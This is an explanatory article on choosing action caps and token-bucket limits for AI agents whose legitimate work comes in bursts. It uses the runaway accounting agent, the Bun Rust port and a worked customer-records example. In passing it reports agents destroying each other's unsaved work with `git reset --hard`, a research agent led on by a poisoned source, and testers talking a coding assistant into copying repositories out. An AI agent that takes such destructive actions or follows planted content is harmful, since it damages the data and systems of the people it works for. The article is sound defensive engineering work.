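# Setting action caps for AI agents whose normal work comes in bursts

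## What an action cap does and why bursts make it hard to set

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, for example to query a database, send a payment request, run a command or write an email. The model uses the result of each call to choose the next one, often for hours with nobody watching. An action cap limits how many actions the agent may take in a given period, say 500 an hour, and is meant to stop a malfunctioning agent before it does much damage. Software outside the agent counts the actions and enforces the cap, so the cap still works when the agent has a fault.

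Action caps have become more necessary as companies let agents do more. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a special report from Google Cloud's security firm, describes a year in which organisations moved from assistants that look things up to systems that make API calls (requests from one program to another) and change live configurations on their own. Permissions, the usual safeguard, control which actions an agent may take but not how many. Microsoft's *Rate Limiting*, a chapter in a tutorial on writing policies for agents, explains that an agent with the right permissions can still call one tool thousands of times in a loop, which can use up a quota, run up a bill or overload a database.

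Microsoft counts tool calls as actions, which is the sensible default. Other units give very different numbers for the same work. One call that starts a test suite can spawn thousands of processes, while a model that reasons for ten minutes before it answers makes no calls but still costs money. In the tutorial's example, the limit is a number in a policy file, and it has no effect unless the application reads it, counts the calls and stops the agent.

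### What the count bounds

If a cap allows N actions an hour and no single action can do more than d of damage, an hour's damage cannot exceed N × d. The cap guarantees only this, but the limit holds without anyone judging whether a particular action was right. Enforcing the cap only requires counting actions, not understanding ledgers or customer records, so it also works against failures that nobody foresaw.

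How useful the cap is then depends on d. If each action is a call that costs a few dollars, d is small and the cap works. If one action can delete a database, d is the value of the database, and a cap of 500 actions an hour won't prevent that loss. Microsoft's sample policy therefore limits the agent to three tool calls and, in the same file, bans a tool called delete_database outright.

The value of d also changes over a long session. According to figures that SC Media quotes from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, an agent that reprocesses its growing history at every turn may cost about $0.001 on the first turn and about $0.50 by turn 100. A counter adds one each time, even though turn 100 costs about 500 times as much as the first.

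### A runaway: the accounting agent

A runaway is an agent that keeps acting at high volume after its actions have stopped serving the task. A much-cited case comes from a Mandiant report, which Help Net Security covered in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). An accounting agent made more than 15,000 high-cost API calls in less than an hour, with no attacker involved. The calls generated about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

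*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes the events in order. Churchill heads a small firm that runs its own agents, and he is retelling Mandiant's case, so his details deserve less weight than the totals. By his account, a global financial-services company had set the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger, with direct read and write access to internal billing databases. The agent came to a record with a corrupted null value (a null marks a field as empty) and called a formatting tool to handle it, but the tool failed. A well-built process would have stopped there or passed the record to a person. The agent instead went into a recursive loop of attempted corrections, each of which triggered more paid calls.

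The agent made 15,000 calls in an hour, or 250 a minute, at about $3.33 each. A cap of 1,000 calls an hour would have stopped it after four minutes and about $3,300 in charges. Churchill imagines a limit that takes effect at call 200, which would have held the charges to about $670. These estimates assume that the calls were evenly spaced and cost the same.

An action cap may not prevent the disrupted transactions, because a bad write to a billing database can do harm on the third call as well as on the ten-thousandth. For this problem, Churchill recommends narrowing the agent's authority so that it only proposes corrections to the ledger, and a person or a second check applies them.

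Neither account gives the agent's ordinary hourly rate, so nobody can tell whether a limit of 200 would have been a sensible precaution or would have stopped the agent every time the accounts department had a busy morning.

### A burst: the Bun port

A burst is a short period of legitimate activity far above the usual level. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes an extreme one. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript, and in May 2026 Jarred Sumner moved its 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days. He reckons that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He used about 50 workflows, which were scripted loops in which some copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote code while others reviewed and corrected it. At the peak 64 copies were working at once, and the whole job cost around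 $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the story ending well. For the purpose of setting a cap, though, his verdict on the new code matters less than the hour-by-hour record of commits that he published. (A commit is a saved batch of changes to a body of code.)

The log contains 6,502 commits, an average of about 25 an hour, but hardly any hour was close to that average. On 6 May the agents made 5 commits between eight and nine in the morning, 458 in the next hour and a peak of 695 in the hour after that. Between one and two in the afternoon they made 3. More than half of all the commits fell on that one day. Some of the unevenness came from a disk problem. Sumner had forgotten to raise the disk speed on the rented machine, and one slow search could freeze all reading and writing for minutes. A cap based on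 this log would have partly reflected that problem rather than the agents' normal work.

A simple counter would have recorded more than 15,000 calls in an hour for the accounting agent. For Bun, it would have recorded 695 commits in the busiest hour, but a commit is a much bigger unit than a call. Before each commit, one agent had to write the code, two more had to review it and another had to apply the fixes. Sumner does not say how many tool calls that took. At 22 per commit, the busiest hour would have had about 15,300 calls, roughly as many as the runaway accounting agent made in an hour.

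Counting each agent's calls separately would still have distinguished the two cases, since 64 agents would have made about 240 calls each, compared with 15,000 for the single runaway agent. Counting calls across the company's whole account would not have, because the totals would have been nearly the same. Measuring spending also gives mixed results, because Bun's port averaged about $625 an hour, far below the runaway's $50,000, but cost more than three times as much in total.

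The two cases differed in whether the work was making progress. Sumner's agents worked through a list of about 16,000 compiler errors, and the number of failing test files later fell from 972 to 23 in two days. The accounting agent was retrying a correction that kept failing. A person could have told the two cases apart by looking at the test results or the unrepaired ledger record, but not by counting actions.

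The number of actions is also a poor guide to their size or danger. Between noon and one o'clock on 4 May, three commits added 251,616 lines to Bun, while the 695 commits of the peak hour added 44,000. About two minutes into the first full run, agents that shared one copy of the code began to interfere with each other's unsaved work, until one ran `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. A counter would record that command as one action. Sumner fixed the problem by forbidding the commands involved, much as Microsoft's sample policy forbids `delete_database`.

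Deliberate misuse doesn't require a high rate of activity either. In a Mandiant test that Help Net Security describes, testers talked an internal coding assistant into copying sensitive repositories to an outside account they controlled.

Survey figures on runaways also mix high volume with malfunction. In Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026), 97% of 250 senior managers of technology spending said that their organisation had seen an agent session escalate beyond its expected cost or activity. A useful job that turned out larger than planned would fit that description. The 36% who reported a material effect on budgets or operations come closer to measuring real trouble, though some of those cases could also be expensive successes. Only 32% had a safeguard that automatically stops an agent stuck repeating itself. Cognizant sells a product for controlling agents' costs, which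 is a reason to treat the 97% with some care.

### Two errors, and two ways to enforce a limit

A trip occurs when an agent exceeds its cap and the limiter halts it until someone resets it. Because a burst and a runaway can produce the same count, a cap can cause a false trip, which halts legitimate work, or a missed runaway, which the cap does not stop or stops only after serious damage. Churchill's limit of 200 would have stopped the accounting agent early, but the same limit on Bun's agents as a group would have halted them repeatedly on 6 May. Loosening a cap makes false trips rarer but missed runaways more likely or more damaging.

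A cap can easily look good if it is tested for only one kind of error. SC Media reports a simulation by the security company Forcepoint in which a research agent read a poisoned source that kept suggesting new subtopics. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10, and it stopped only because the demonstration ended. With a call budget, a limit on search depth and a "circuit breaker" that ended the run when tasks multiplied too fast, the agent made one call, for $0.02. The simulation applied all three controls at once, so the result does not show how much the call budget contributed. The comparison also did not include a legitimate research job with many subtopics, which these controls might wrongly stop.

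A limiter can also throttle an agent, slowing or queuing its actions without halting it. Microsoft's tutorial shows both methods and suggests using them together. The application stops the agent after a total number of calls. It throttles the agent with a token bucket, a limiter that lets a few calls through at once, then refuses more until its permits refill, and reports how long the wait will be.

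A throttle does little harm to a legitimate burst, because the job only finishes late. But it also lets a runaway agent keep acting at the permitted rate, and because nothing has halted, people may not check on it.

### The same count from an honest job and a faulty one

Suppose a company has an agent that updates customer records, and each update counts as one action. The agent usually makes about 40 updates an hour. Its 99th-percentile rate, which it exceeds in only one hour in a hundred, is 220. At the end of each month, a billing job raises the rate to 900 an hour for three hours, or 2,700 updates in all. Those three hours are less than 1% of the roughly 720 in a month, so the 99th percentile stays well below 900. A runaway agent could make 4,800 updates an hour in a fast loop, or 900 in a slower loop where each attempt waits for a reply from another system.

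| Activity | Actions an hour | Actions a minute | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual hour | about 40 | under 1 | most of the month |
| 99th-percentile hour | 220 | about 4 | an hour at a time |
| Month-end job | 900 | 15 | three hours |
| Slow runaway | 900 | 15 | until something stops it |
| Fast runaway | 4,800 | 80 | until something stops it |

The fast runaway is easy to handle with a cap. A limit of 1,000 actions an hour doesn't interrupt the month-end job, and it stops the fast loop after twelve and a half minutes. By then the agent has made 1,000 wrong updates, which may cause somebody trouble, but the damage is known and limited.

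The same cap never stops the slow runaway. Lowering it to 500 would stop the slow runaway after 33 minutes, but it would also stop the month-end job every month with 2,200 updates still to make. Throttling the agent to 220 updates an hour avoids the halt but stretches the month-end job from three hours to more than twelve, and a runaway at that pace still spoils 5,280 records a day.

For three hours, the month-end billing job and the slow runaway both take fifteen actions a minute. Any plain hourly cap that lets the billing job finish therefore also lets the runaway make 2,700 wrong updates in the same time, and 21,600 in a day if nobody notices.

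## Measuring an agent's normal use

The customer-records agent's hourly figures (about 40 usually, 220 at the 99th percentile and 900 at month-end) make up a baseline, the measured pattern of an agent's normal activity. Producing one takes five steps, in this order:

1. Choose what to count, and over what window of time.
2. Keep separate counts for actions that people can undo and actions that they can't.
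3. Collect enough history.
4. Read off the high percentiles.
5. Mark the peaks that fall on known dates.

### What to count, and over how long

AWS's security guidance page *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* advises companies to choose measures that suit each agent's work, such as outbound emails for a customer-support agent, commits and commands for a coding agent, or the number of queries for a data-analysis agent. AWS warns that generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections. It gives no data for this, but a rate of ten actions a minute that is normal for a coding agent running commands may be a disaster for a support agent sending emails.

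The log should include failed attempts and retries, because a runaway agent may produce little else. Each entry should also name the agent and the job it was doing. Model providers can't always supply these labels afterwards. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no reliable way to group requests from its customers' software into sessions. A company that wants a baseline for each agent therefore has to attach the labels itself.

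The window matters as much as the unit. A per-minute cap needs a baseline counted by the minute, not an hourly figure divided by 60, because 40 updates in an hour may all arrive in the same minute. Counting by clock hour can also understate a burst. If 900 updates are spread evenly from 2:30 to 3:30, each clock hour shows 450, while a sliding window, which always counts the last sixty minutes, shows 900. If the limiter uses a sliding window and the baseline uses clock hours, the cap will come out too low. The easiest precaution is to store the time of every action and count later, with the same window as the limiter.

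Irreversible actions need a separate count because they are so rare that a large increase in them barely changes the total. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share for a particular agent could be very different, and the sample leans towards coding, where agents make many calls in a row. If an agent makes 1,000 calls an hour, eight of them irreversible, an increase from eight to eighty raises the total only to 1,072, which looks like a normal hour.

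*Dynamic Agent Rate Limiting*, a documentation page from the security software vendor Akto, similarly separates operations by resource use. It recommends lower limits for resource-intensive operations, such as file writes and database queries, and higher limits for read-only operations.

Percentiles don't help much with the rarest actions. An agent that emails customers twice a day sends no emails in most hours, and the 99th percentile of its hourly count is probably one. The company has to base its cap on how many wrong emails it could tolerate.

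### Why the mean misleads

A common rule is to treat a value as unusual if it is more than three standard deviations above the mean (the standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean). If an agent's hourly action counts followed a bell curve, only 0.135% of hours, or about 12 hours a year, would exceed that level. But these counts are usually skewed. They can't fall below zero, most hours are quiet, and a few are very busy.

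Suppose the customer-records agent's hourly updates in ordinary use follow a log-normal curve, which is lopsided with a long right tail, fitted to its usual 40 updates and its 99th percentile of 220. The mean is then about 50 and the standard deviation about 38, so the rule gives a threshold of roughly 165. Ordinary work exceeds that threshold in about 1.8% of hours, or some 157 hours a year, which is thirteen times as many as the bell curve predicts.

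Extreme hours also have a large effect on the threshold, because the standard deviation is based on the square of each hour's distance from the mean. Adding the 36 month-end hours to a year of data raises the threshold from 165 to about 250, which is still far too low for the billing job. If nobody removed it from the log, a single hour of the fast runaway, at 4,800 updates, would raise the threshold to about 600 in a month of otherwise ordinary data. The 99th percentile for the same month would hardly change, because it depends on how many hours lie above it and the runaway adds only one.

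### How much history a high percentile needs

Estimating a high percentile takes a lot of data. If hours are independent, the chance that none of n hours exceeds the true 99th percentile is 0.99 to the power n. With two days of data, or 48 hourly counts, that chance is 62%. It falls to 5% after about 300 hours, or twelve and a half days.

Software will calculate a 99th percentile from only 48 hourly counts, usually by interpolating between the two largest. The result then depends on just the two busiest hours in those two days.

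| History | Hourly counts | Expected hours above the 99th percentile | Expected hours above the 99.9th percentile | Month-ends included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 48 | 0.5 | 0.05 | usually none |
| 2 weeks | 336 | 3 | 0.3 | none or one |
| 30 days | 720 | 7 | 0.7 | one |
| 90 days | 2,160 | 22 | 2 | three |
| 1 year | 8,760 | 88 | 9 | twelve |

Even with a month of data, the 95% confidence interval for the 99th percentile runs from about the fourteenth-highest hourly count to the third-highest, assuming the 720 hours are independent. For the customer-records agent, that would be about 175 to 900, because the three highest counts come from the month-end hours. A year of data narrows the interval to roughly 205 to 245.

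Real data contain less information than these figures imply, because busy hours come in runs. The 36 month-end hours in a year amount to only 12 separate events of three hours each. They make up 0.41% of the year's 8,760 hours, so of the two most commonly used percentiles, the 99th (220) falls below month-end activity and the 99.9th (900) falls within it.

Both figures are correct, but neither describes the agent well, because 220 leaves out the billing job and 900 doesn't show that the agent needs that rate for only three hours a month.

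For this reason, the baseline should list known peaks separately, each with its date, length, hourly rate and type of action. The finance department can say when it closes the books, and the engineers can say when they plan to migrate a database. No practical amount of logging replaces asking them, because a year of data contains only one year-end. Once the month-end hours are listed separately, the analyst can remove them and calculate the percentile of the remaining hours. In the one-month example, this narrows the interval from 175–900 to about 160–240.

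Idle hours also affect usage percentiles. If an agent works 40 hours of a 168-hour week, the busiest 1% of all hours is about 4% of its working hours, so the 99th percentile across all hours is only about the 96th percentile across working hours. The analyst should exclude idle hours, or at least state whether the figure includes them.

### Akto's default settings

The documented defaults of Akto, a commercial product, are very different from this. Akto calculates a limit for each component of an agent system from two days of traffic, counted in a five-minute sliding window. The limit is the 75th percentile plus 20%, and enforcement begins when the confidence score for the pattern reaches 0.5. The documentation gives no formula for that score.

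For the customer-records agent, the 75th percentile of ordinary hours is about 63 updates, and adding 20% gives 76. The table below compares that with other readings, converted to hourly limits and based on the same log-normal curve.

| Reading used as the limit | Updates an hour | Ordinary hours above it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile plus 20% | 76 | about 124 |
| 95th percentile plus 20% | 146 | about 20 |
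| Mean plus three standard deviations | 165 | about 13 |
| 99th percentile | 220 | about 4 |
| 99.9th percentile | 900 | almost none |

With Akto's defaults, the limit would interfere with about one in six ordinary hours. If it throttled the agent to 76 updates an hour, the month-end job would take about a day and a half instead of three hours. Even if the two days included month-end, the 75th percentile would barely change, because the job fills only 3 of the 48 hours, or 6%. In five-minute windows, the 20% margin leaves almost no extra room, because it adds only one update to a count of five.

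The comparison is somewhat unfair to Akto, because its product mainly guards against people who call an agent too often. Its documentation describes the 75th percentile as the number of requests made by 75% of "users/agents", so the software may be ranking callers rather than hours. In that case, a limit that most callers never reach could be sensible. Akto also offers the 90th and 95th percentiles for traffic that comes in bursts, as well as fixed limits and a monitoring mode. But a quarter of whatever it ranks lies above the 75th percentile by definition, and a 20% margin is small for skewed data. For expensive agents, Akto recommends a shorter baseline than usual so that the limit adapts quickly, but this leaves even fewer data points for estimating the limit.

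### How much agents' work varies

Little public data exists on agents' normal activity, and the best of it measures time or tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which providers bill by) instead of actions. This data is still useful for judging how skewed the work is and how quickly a baseline goes out of date.

Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works in one turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. By then, one turn in a thousand lasted at least sixty times as long as the median.

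From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space reads the chart as showing a rebound after the release of a new model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic emphasises that the earlier rise was smooth across model releases, so someone setting caps could not have relied on release dates to know when to measure again. The median did not show these changes.

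These turns come from one company's coding product, and their length is an imperfect measure of how many actions the agent took. For example, an agent that hands work to several copies of itself can finish sooner while making more calls.

The amount of work also varies between runs of the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. On average, the largest of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. The problems that took the most tokens also varied most from run to run. Since later steps use more tokens than earlier ones, the differences in the number of actions were probably smaller.

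When the same model tackled the same problem several times, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. This makes a normal baseline harder to define, because some of the busiest hours in a log of honest use will show an agent repeating the same steps on a task that it later abandons or fails. An analyst who has time to read only a few dozen hours of the log should start with the busiest ones, to see whether they contain useful work.

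Changing the model can shift the whole baseline. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The models' ranking by token use was roughly the same on problems they all solved and on problems they all failed. The models all date from 2025, and companies have since replaced many of them, which is a reason to expect more such shifts.

Agents can use very different amounts of computation for the same number of interactions. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), seven models developed game-playing programs under the same limits on test matches. Their total use ranged from 260 million to 1,454 million tokens. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.5 million tokens on one game and 89 million on another, nearly 60 times as many. A baseline measured on one kind of job may therefore be a poor predictor of use on another.

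### Baselines that follow the fault

Continually recalculating the baseline from recent data lets it follow changes in normal work, but this can fail, as Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026) found in *Autonomous Topology Mutation*. Their system splits an overloaded agent into two specialised ones. It combines six signs of strain, including queue length, tool errors and immediate retries, into one index, and splits the agent when the index exceeds a threshold at three readings in a row.

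In an early version, the threshold was the 95th percentile of all readings so far, recalculated as new ones came in. During a sustained overload, the high readings kept raising the threshold, so the trigger never fired. The team noticed this in an end-to-end trial and changed the software to calculate the threshold only once, from the first 20 readings. When they ran the trial again, the overload began at reading 38 and the trigger fired at reading 41.

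That is one trial of one system, but the fault comes from the arithmetic and could occur in others. If an agent runs away at 900 updates an hour for eight hours, those hours make up more than 1% of the 720 in a rolling 30-day history, and the 99th percentile of hourly counts becomes 900. A cap that halts the agent at once prevents this, because the runaway ends before it can fill the history. The danger is greater where the limiter only throttles or sends an alert, or where activity rises so slowly that no single day exceeds the threshold. AWS and Akto recommend baselines that adapt to changing use, but neither explains how to keep a long malfunction out of the data.

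Freezing the threshold also has drawbacks. The 95th percentile of 20 readings depends almost entirely on the highest two, so one odd reading during the warm-up can distort the threshold for as long as it stays frozen. A frozen baseline for Claude Code's longest turns would also have been badly out of date within three months. A reasonable compromise is to calculate the baseline from a fixed past period, exclude hours that people have identified as malfunctions, and have a person compare the new baseline with the old one before the new one takes effect.

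An existing cap can make an agent's normal use look lower than it is. If the log contains only the actions that the limiter allowed, no hourly count can exceed the cap, however much legitimate work was waiting. The resulting baseline makes the cap look high enough even when it wasn't. Logging refused and queued actions too avoids this problem.

### When the meter reads zero

Google had an outage on 14 December 2020 after automation set a storage quota from a faulty measurement. No AI agents were involved, but the quota was based on measured use, much like an automatic cap. According to the incident report quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020), Google had registered its User ID Service, which holds a unique identifier for every account, with a new quota system in October. Parts of the old system remained and wrongly reported the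 service's usage as zero.

A grace period delayed enforcement at first. When it expired, the automated system cut the quota because the service appeared to be using nothing. The account database could no longer write new data, its existing data soon became outdated, and the service rejected outdated data for security reasons. Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they didn't cover the case where the reported load for a single service was zero.

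Google couldn't verify the logins of any of its user accounts for 47 minutes, from 03:46 to 04:33 Pacific time, according to the statement quoted in The Interface's *Here is what caused the Google outage last week* (2020). Engineers identified the cause and a possible fix 25 minutes after the quota cut, according to the timeline in *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020), an incident record from GitLab, which the outage affected.

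The calculation may have been correct for the number it received. An action cap could go wrong in the same way if a change to the logging system stopped it recording an agent's calls while the agent kept working. Software that recalculates caps should therefore treat a sudden zero as a missing measurement and keep the old cap until someone has investigated. It also helps to compare the log with a second source, such as the provider's bill or the number of records changed. The grace period gave Google about two months in which such a comparison could have exposed the error, but a grace period is useful only if somebody checks the figures before it ends.

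### An agent with no history

A new agent has no log, but a company can often estimate its normal use before it starts from logs of the work it will take over. Before the customer-records agent existed, people or scripts updated the same records, and the billing system can show that 2,700 of them change at month-end. If the company wants those updates finished in three hours, the agent needs to make 900 an hour.

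Records of the old work give the number of items but not how many calls the agent makes for each, which trial runs can measure. Bai and colleagues found that two runs of the same job commonly differ by a factor of two, which is a reason to run each trial job several times. They also found that experts' estimates of difficulty predicted token use poorly, so a broad mix of jobs is better than only those that look difficult. Of the problems that experts expected to take a person less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

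An agent's forecast of its own use is a poor substitute for measurement. Bai and colleagues also had the models inspect each problem and predict their token use before starting. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39 (1 would be a perfect correlation), and all the models tended to predict too little. A cap based on these predictions would stop a lot of legitimate work. The predictions may still help identify jobs that are likely to be unusually large, so that a person can look at them first.

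Until the company has a real baseline, it can enforce a provisional cap based on the damage it could accept. If correcting a wrong update costs $2 and the company can tolerate a loss of $1,000 an hour, the cap is 500 updates an hour, with a separate arrangement for month-end. The company can also run a tighter cap, based on the trials, in shadow mode, which records the updates the cap would have stopped but lets them through. Akto's monitoring mode can be used for this.

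After about two weeks, the log will probably contain at least one hour above the true 99th percentile, and after a month it will contain the first month-end. Three months give about 22 such hours and three month-ends, which is reasonable for a first proper baseline if the work has stayed the same. If the company switches to another model, the old counts may no longer apply, and the trial runs are worth repeating before the new model goes live.

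## Choosing the limit and the burst allowance

Turning the customer-records agent's baseline into a cap requires a number and a rule for which actions the limiter adds together. Two limiters that both allow "1,000 an hour" can let through very different numbers of actions if their rules differ.

### Fixed and sliding windows

With a fixed window, the software keeps one counter, which goes up by one with each action and resets to zero at the start of every clock hour. The agent trips if the counter passes the limit. This takes hardly any memory, but it can let through up to twice the limit in a short time around a reset. In an example from the documentation of PyCurb, a Python library for network requests, a client with a limit of 100 requests a minute sends 100 just before one minute ends and 100 just after the next begins, and all 200 pass within about two milliseconds.

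The same thing can happen more slowly with an agent. Suppose the cap is 1,000 updates per clock hour and the fast runaway, at 80 updates a minute, begins at 1:47:30. It makes its thousandth wrong update at 2:00:00, just as the counter resets, and another thousand by 2:12:30. The company then has 2,000 wrong records, twice what the cap seems to allow.

A sliding window has no such boundary, and the limiter can enforce it without counting every action from the last sixty minutes. If no hour may contain more than 1,000 actions, any 1,001 consecutive actions must take at least an hour. The limiter therefore only needs to look up the action 1,000 places back and refuse the new one if less than an hour has passed since then. *On Traffic Characterization in Time-Sensitive Networking and Deterministic Networking* (Jiang, 2026) proves that this test is enough for network packets, and the proof applies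 equally to tool calls. The limiter still has to store the times of the last 1,000 actions for each agent.

Some products save this memory by estimating the count. Upstash, a database company, offers a limiter that adds a share of the previous window's count to the current one, assuming the earlier actions were spread evenly. With a one-hour window, it adds three-quarters of the previous hour's count when a quarter of the current hour has passed.

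Estimating the count for the last sixty minutes by assuming that the previous clock hour's updates were evenly spread works badly for bursts. If the agent made 900 updates between 2:50 and 3:00 and none since, the estimate at 3:15 is 675, because three-quarters of the previous hour falls within the last sixty minutes. A cap of 1,000 would allow 325 more, which makes 1,225 in that period. If the 900 updates came between 2:00 and 2:10 instead, the estimate would still be 675, although the true count is zero.

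### Token buckets

A window uses one number to control both how much an agent does over a long period and how much it does at once. A token bucket has a separate number for each:

1. The bucket starts full, with b permits.
2. Before each action, the limiter takes one permit.
3. Permits return at a rate of r an hour until the bucket holds b again.
4. If no permit is left, the limiter refuses the action.

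In Microsoft's tutorial, the bucket holds three permits and gains one a second. If five requests arrive at once, the first three pass and the other two fail. Another can pass a second later. Used this way, the bucket throttles the agent, but the software can also treat an empty bucket as a trip, as the designs below do.

In any period of t hours, a token bucket lets through at most b + r × t actions, because the agent can use only the permits it had at the start and those that arrived since. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) derives the same bound for a budget that limits an agent's access rights, with an extra term for any top-ups from the owner. Nobody has yet tested the scheme it proposes.

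This bound matters when a company replaces a window with a bucket. Jiang shows that work which never exceeds N actions in any T hours fits a bucket with b = N and r = N/T. But that bucket can also let through more than N actions in T hours. With b = 1,000 and r = 1,000 per hour, for example, it can pass 2,000 actions in an hour, the same double burst that a fixed window allows. To keep every hour within 1,000 actions, b + r must be at most 1,000.

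The limiter also has to take the permit before the action happens, rather than react to damage afterwards. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents responding to the same price alert at a company willing to risk $250,000. One safeguard halted all the agents once observed losses reached that amount. Losses ended 3% over the limit when the safeguard had instant information, but reached 2.2 times the limit when its information was fifty time steps old.

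### The smallest bucket that passes the recorded work

Once someone has chosen a refill rate, the log gives the smallest burst allowance that would have let all the recorded work through:

b = the largest value, over all intervals, of (actions in the interval − r × length of the interval)

*Quasi-Deterministic Burstiness Bound for Aggregate of Independent, Periodic Flows* (Tabatabaee, Bouillard and Le Boudec, 2023) defines the burstiness of network traffic this way. The subtraction removes the actions that the refill covers, and the bucket has to supply the rest.

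A program can find b in one pass through the log, without checking every interval. It keeps a tally that starts at zero. At each action, it subtracts the permits that have refilled since the previous action, without going below zero, and then adds one. The highest value the tally reaches is b.

If the customer-records agent's updates arrive evenly within each hour and r = 300, the refill covers an ordinary hour, even a busy one with 220 updates. During the billing job, the tally rises by 900 − 300 = 600 an hour and reaches 1,800 after three hours. No other interval gives a larger value, because including an extra ordinary hour would lower the tally by about 300 − 40 = 260, and leaving out an hour of the job would lower it by 600. The smallest bucket therefore has b = 1,800.

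A higher refill rate needs a smaller bucket:

| Refill rate (r) | Smallest burst allowance (b) | Most actions possible in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,800 | 2,100 |
| 500 | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| 700 | 600 | 1,300 |
| 900 | almost none | about 900 |

Raising r by 100 permits an hour reduces b by 300, because the job lasts three hours. Other logs give a curve instead of a straight line. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues, 2024) proves that this curve is always convex, so each further equal increase in r reduces b by the same amount or less. The bucket size depends on long busy periods when r is low and only on short bursts when r is high.

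They also show why this measure is useful alongside percentiles, which can miss a single large burst. They took six minutes of traffic from a working data centre, including one large spike, and made a copy with the spike removed. With the original traffic, a noticeable queue built up even on a link that could carry twenty times the average, but with the copy, this happened only when the link was nearly full. The same calculation gives the length of the worst burst, which is three hours for the customer-records agent.

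As with the baseline, the analyst has to remove known malfunctions from the log before applying the rule, because the rule treats everything in the log as work that should pass. If an hour of the fast runaway remained, the smallest bucket at r = 300 would hold 4,500 permits, enough to let the same fault run for another hour.

The smallest bucket also leaves no room for the job to grow or speed up. The billing job would need 1,980 permits if it had 10% more records and kept the same pace, or 2,100 if it made the same 2,700 updates in two hours. Parkinson and colleagues suggest replaying honest and malicious traces against many settings, then showing the owner several candidates that trade interruptions against exposure. A company could do the same with r and b.

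### How much a runaway can do before it trips

Permits that the billing job can spend are also available to a runaway. Suppose the bucket is full, as it usually will be when the agent makes 40 updates an hour and gains 300 permits. If a runaway acts at a rate of v an hour, and v is greater than r, the bucket loses v − r permits an hour. It is empty after

b / (v − r) hours,

and by then the agent has taken

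v × b / (v − r) actions.

A runaway always takes more than b actions before it trips, because permits keep arriving while the bucket drains. A very fast runaway takes only slightly more than b. As v falls towards r, the number of actions grows without limit, and a runaway at or below r never trips. A slower runaway therefore does more damage before it trips, although people have longer to notice it.

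A larger burst allowance therefore also lets a failing agent do more damage. Anyone who asks for another 1,000 permits to finish a large job is also asking the company to accept at least 1,000 more wrong actions if the agent fails with a full bucket.

Mohammadi found the same trade-off with a budget measured in money. When the budget equalled the company's $250,000 loss tolerance, the agents could make all their routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of the purchases the alert prompted. Doubling the budget allowed more of those purchases, but losses exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of the simulated runs.

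### Four designs for the customer-records agent

The table compares four token buckets for the running example. The runaway figures assume a full bucket, and those for design C apply outside the month-end hours.

| Design | r | b | Month-end job | Fast runaway (4,800 an hour) | Slow runaway (900 an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 1,800 | passes | trips after 1,920 updates, in 24 minutes | trips after 2,700 updates, in 3 hours |
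| B | 1,000 | 100 | passes | trips after about 126 updates, in 95 seconds | never trips |
| C | 300 | 200, rising to 1,800 in the announced month-end hours | passes | trips after about 213 updates, in 2 minutes 40 seconds | trips after 300 updates, in 20 minutes |
| D | 300 | 200 | trips after 20 minutes | trips after about 213 updates, in 2 minutes 40 seconds | trips after 300 updates, in 20 minutes |

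At a refill rate of 300, Design A is the smallest bucket that doesn't block the billing job. Its large burst allowance is available all month, although the job needs it for only three hours. A slow runaway can therefore make as many wrong updates on any day as the billing job makes correct updates at month-end.

Design B refills faster than the billing job works, so it needs only a small burst allowance. It stops the fast runaway sooner than the other designs do. But it never stops a runaway at 900 an hour, and its small bucket relies heavily on updates arriving evenly. If the billing job sent 150 updates at once every ten minutes, its average would still be 900 an hour, but the first batch would trip design B. Design A would need only 50 more permits to handle the same batches.

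Design C keeps the burst allowance small except during the three month-end hours, when the company expects to need a larger one. The higher limit in those hours is a scheduled allowance, which applies only during an announced period and then ends automatically. During those hours, C is as permissive as A. For the rest of the month, a slow runaway makes 300 wrong updates instead of 2,700.

Design D is C without the schedule. It trips at every month-end after 300 updates, with 2,400 still to make. The two designs behave the same way for about 717 of the 720 hours in a month, so a company that tests only on ordinary days could easily mistake D for C.

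Design C is the best of the four when the largest jobs have known dates. It doesn't help with large jobs that arrive unannounced, such as an urgent data repair. For those, the company has to accept something like design A or have someone grant an allowance at the time. The total harm from each design over a year depends on how much harm a false trip and a wrong update each cause.

### Starting and ending a scheduled allowance

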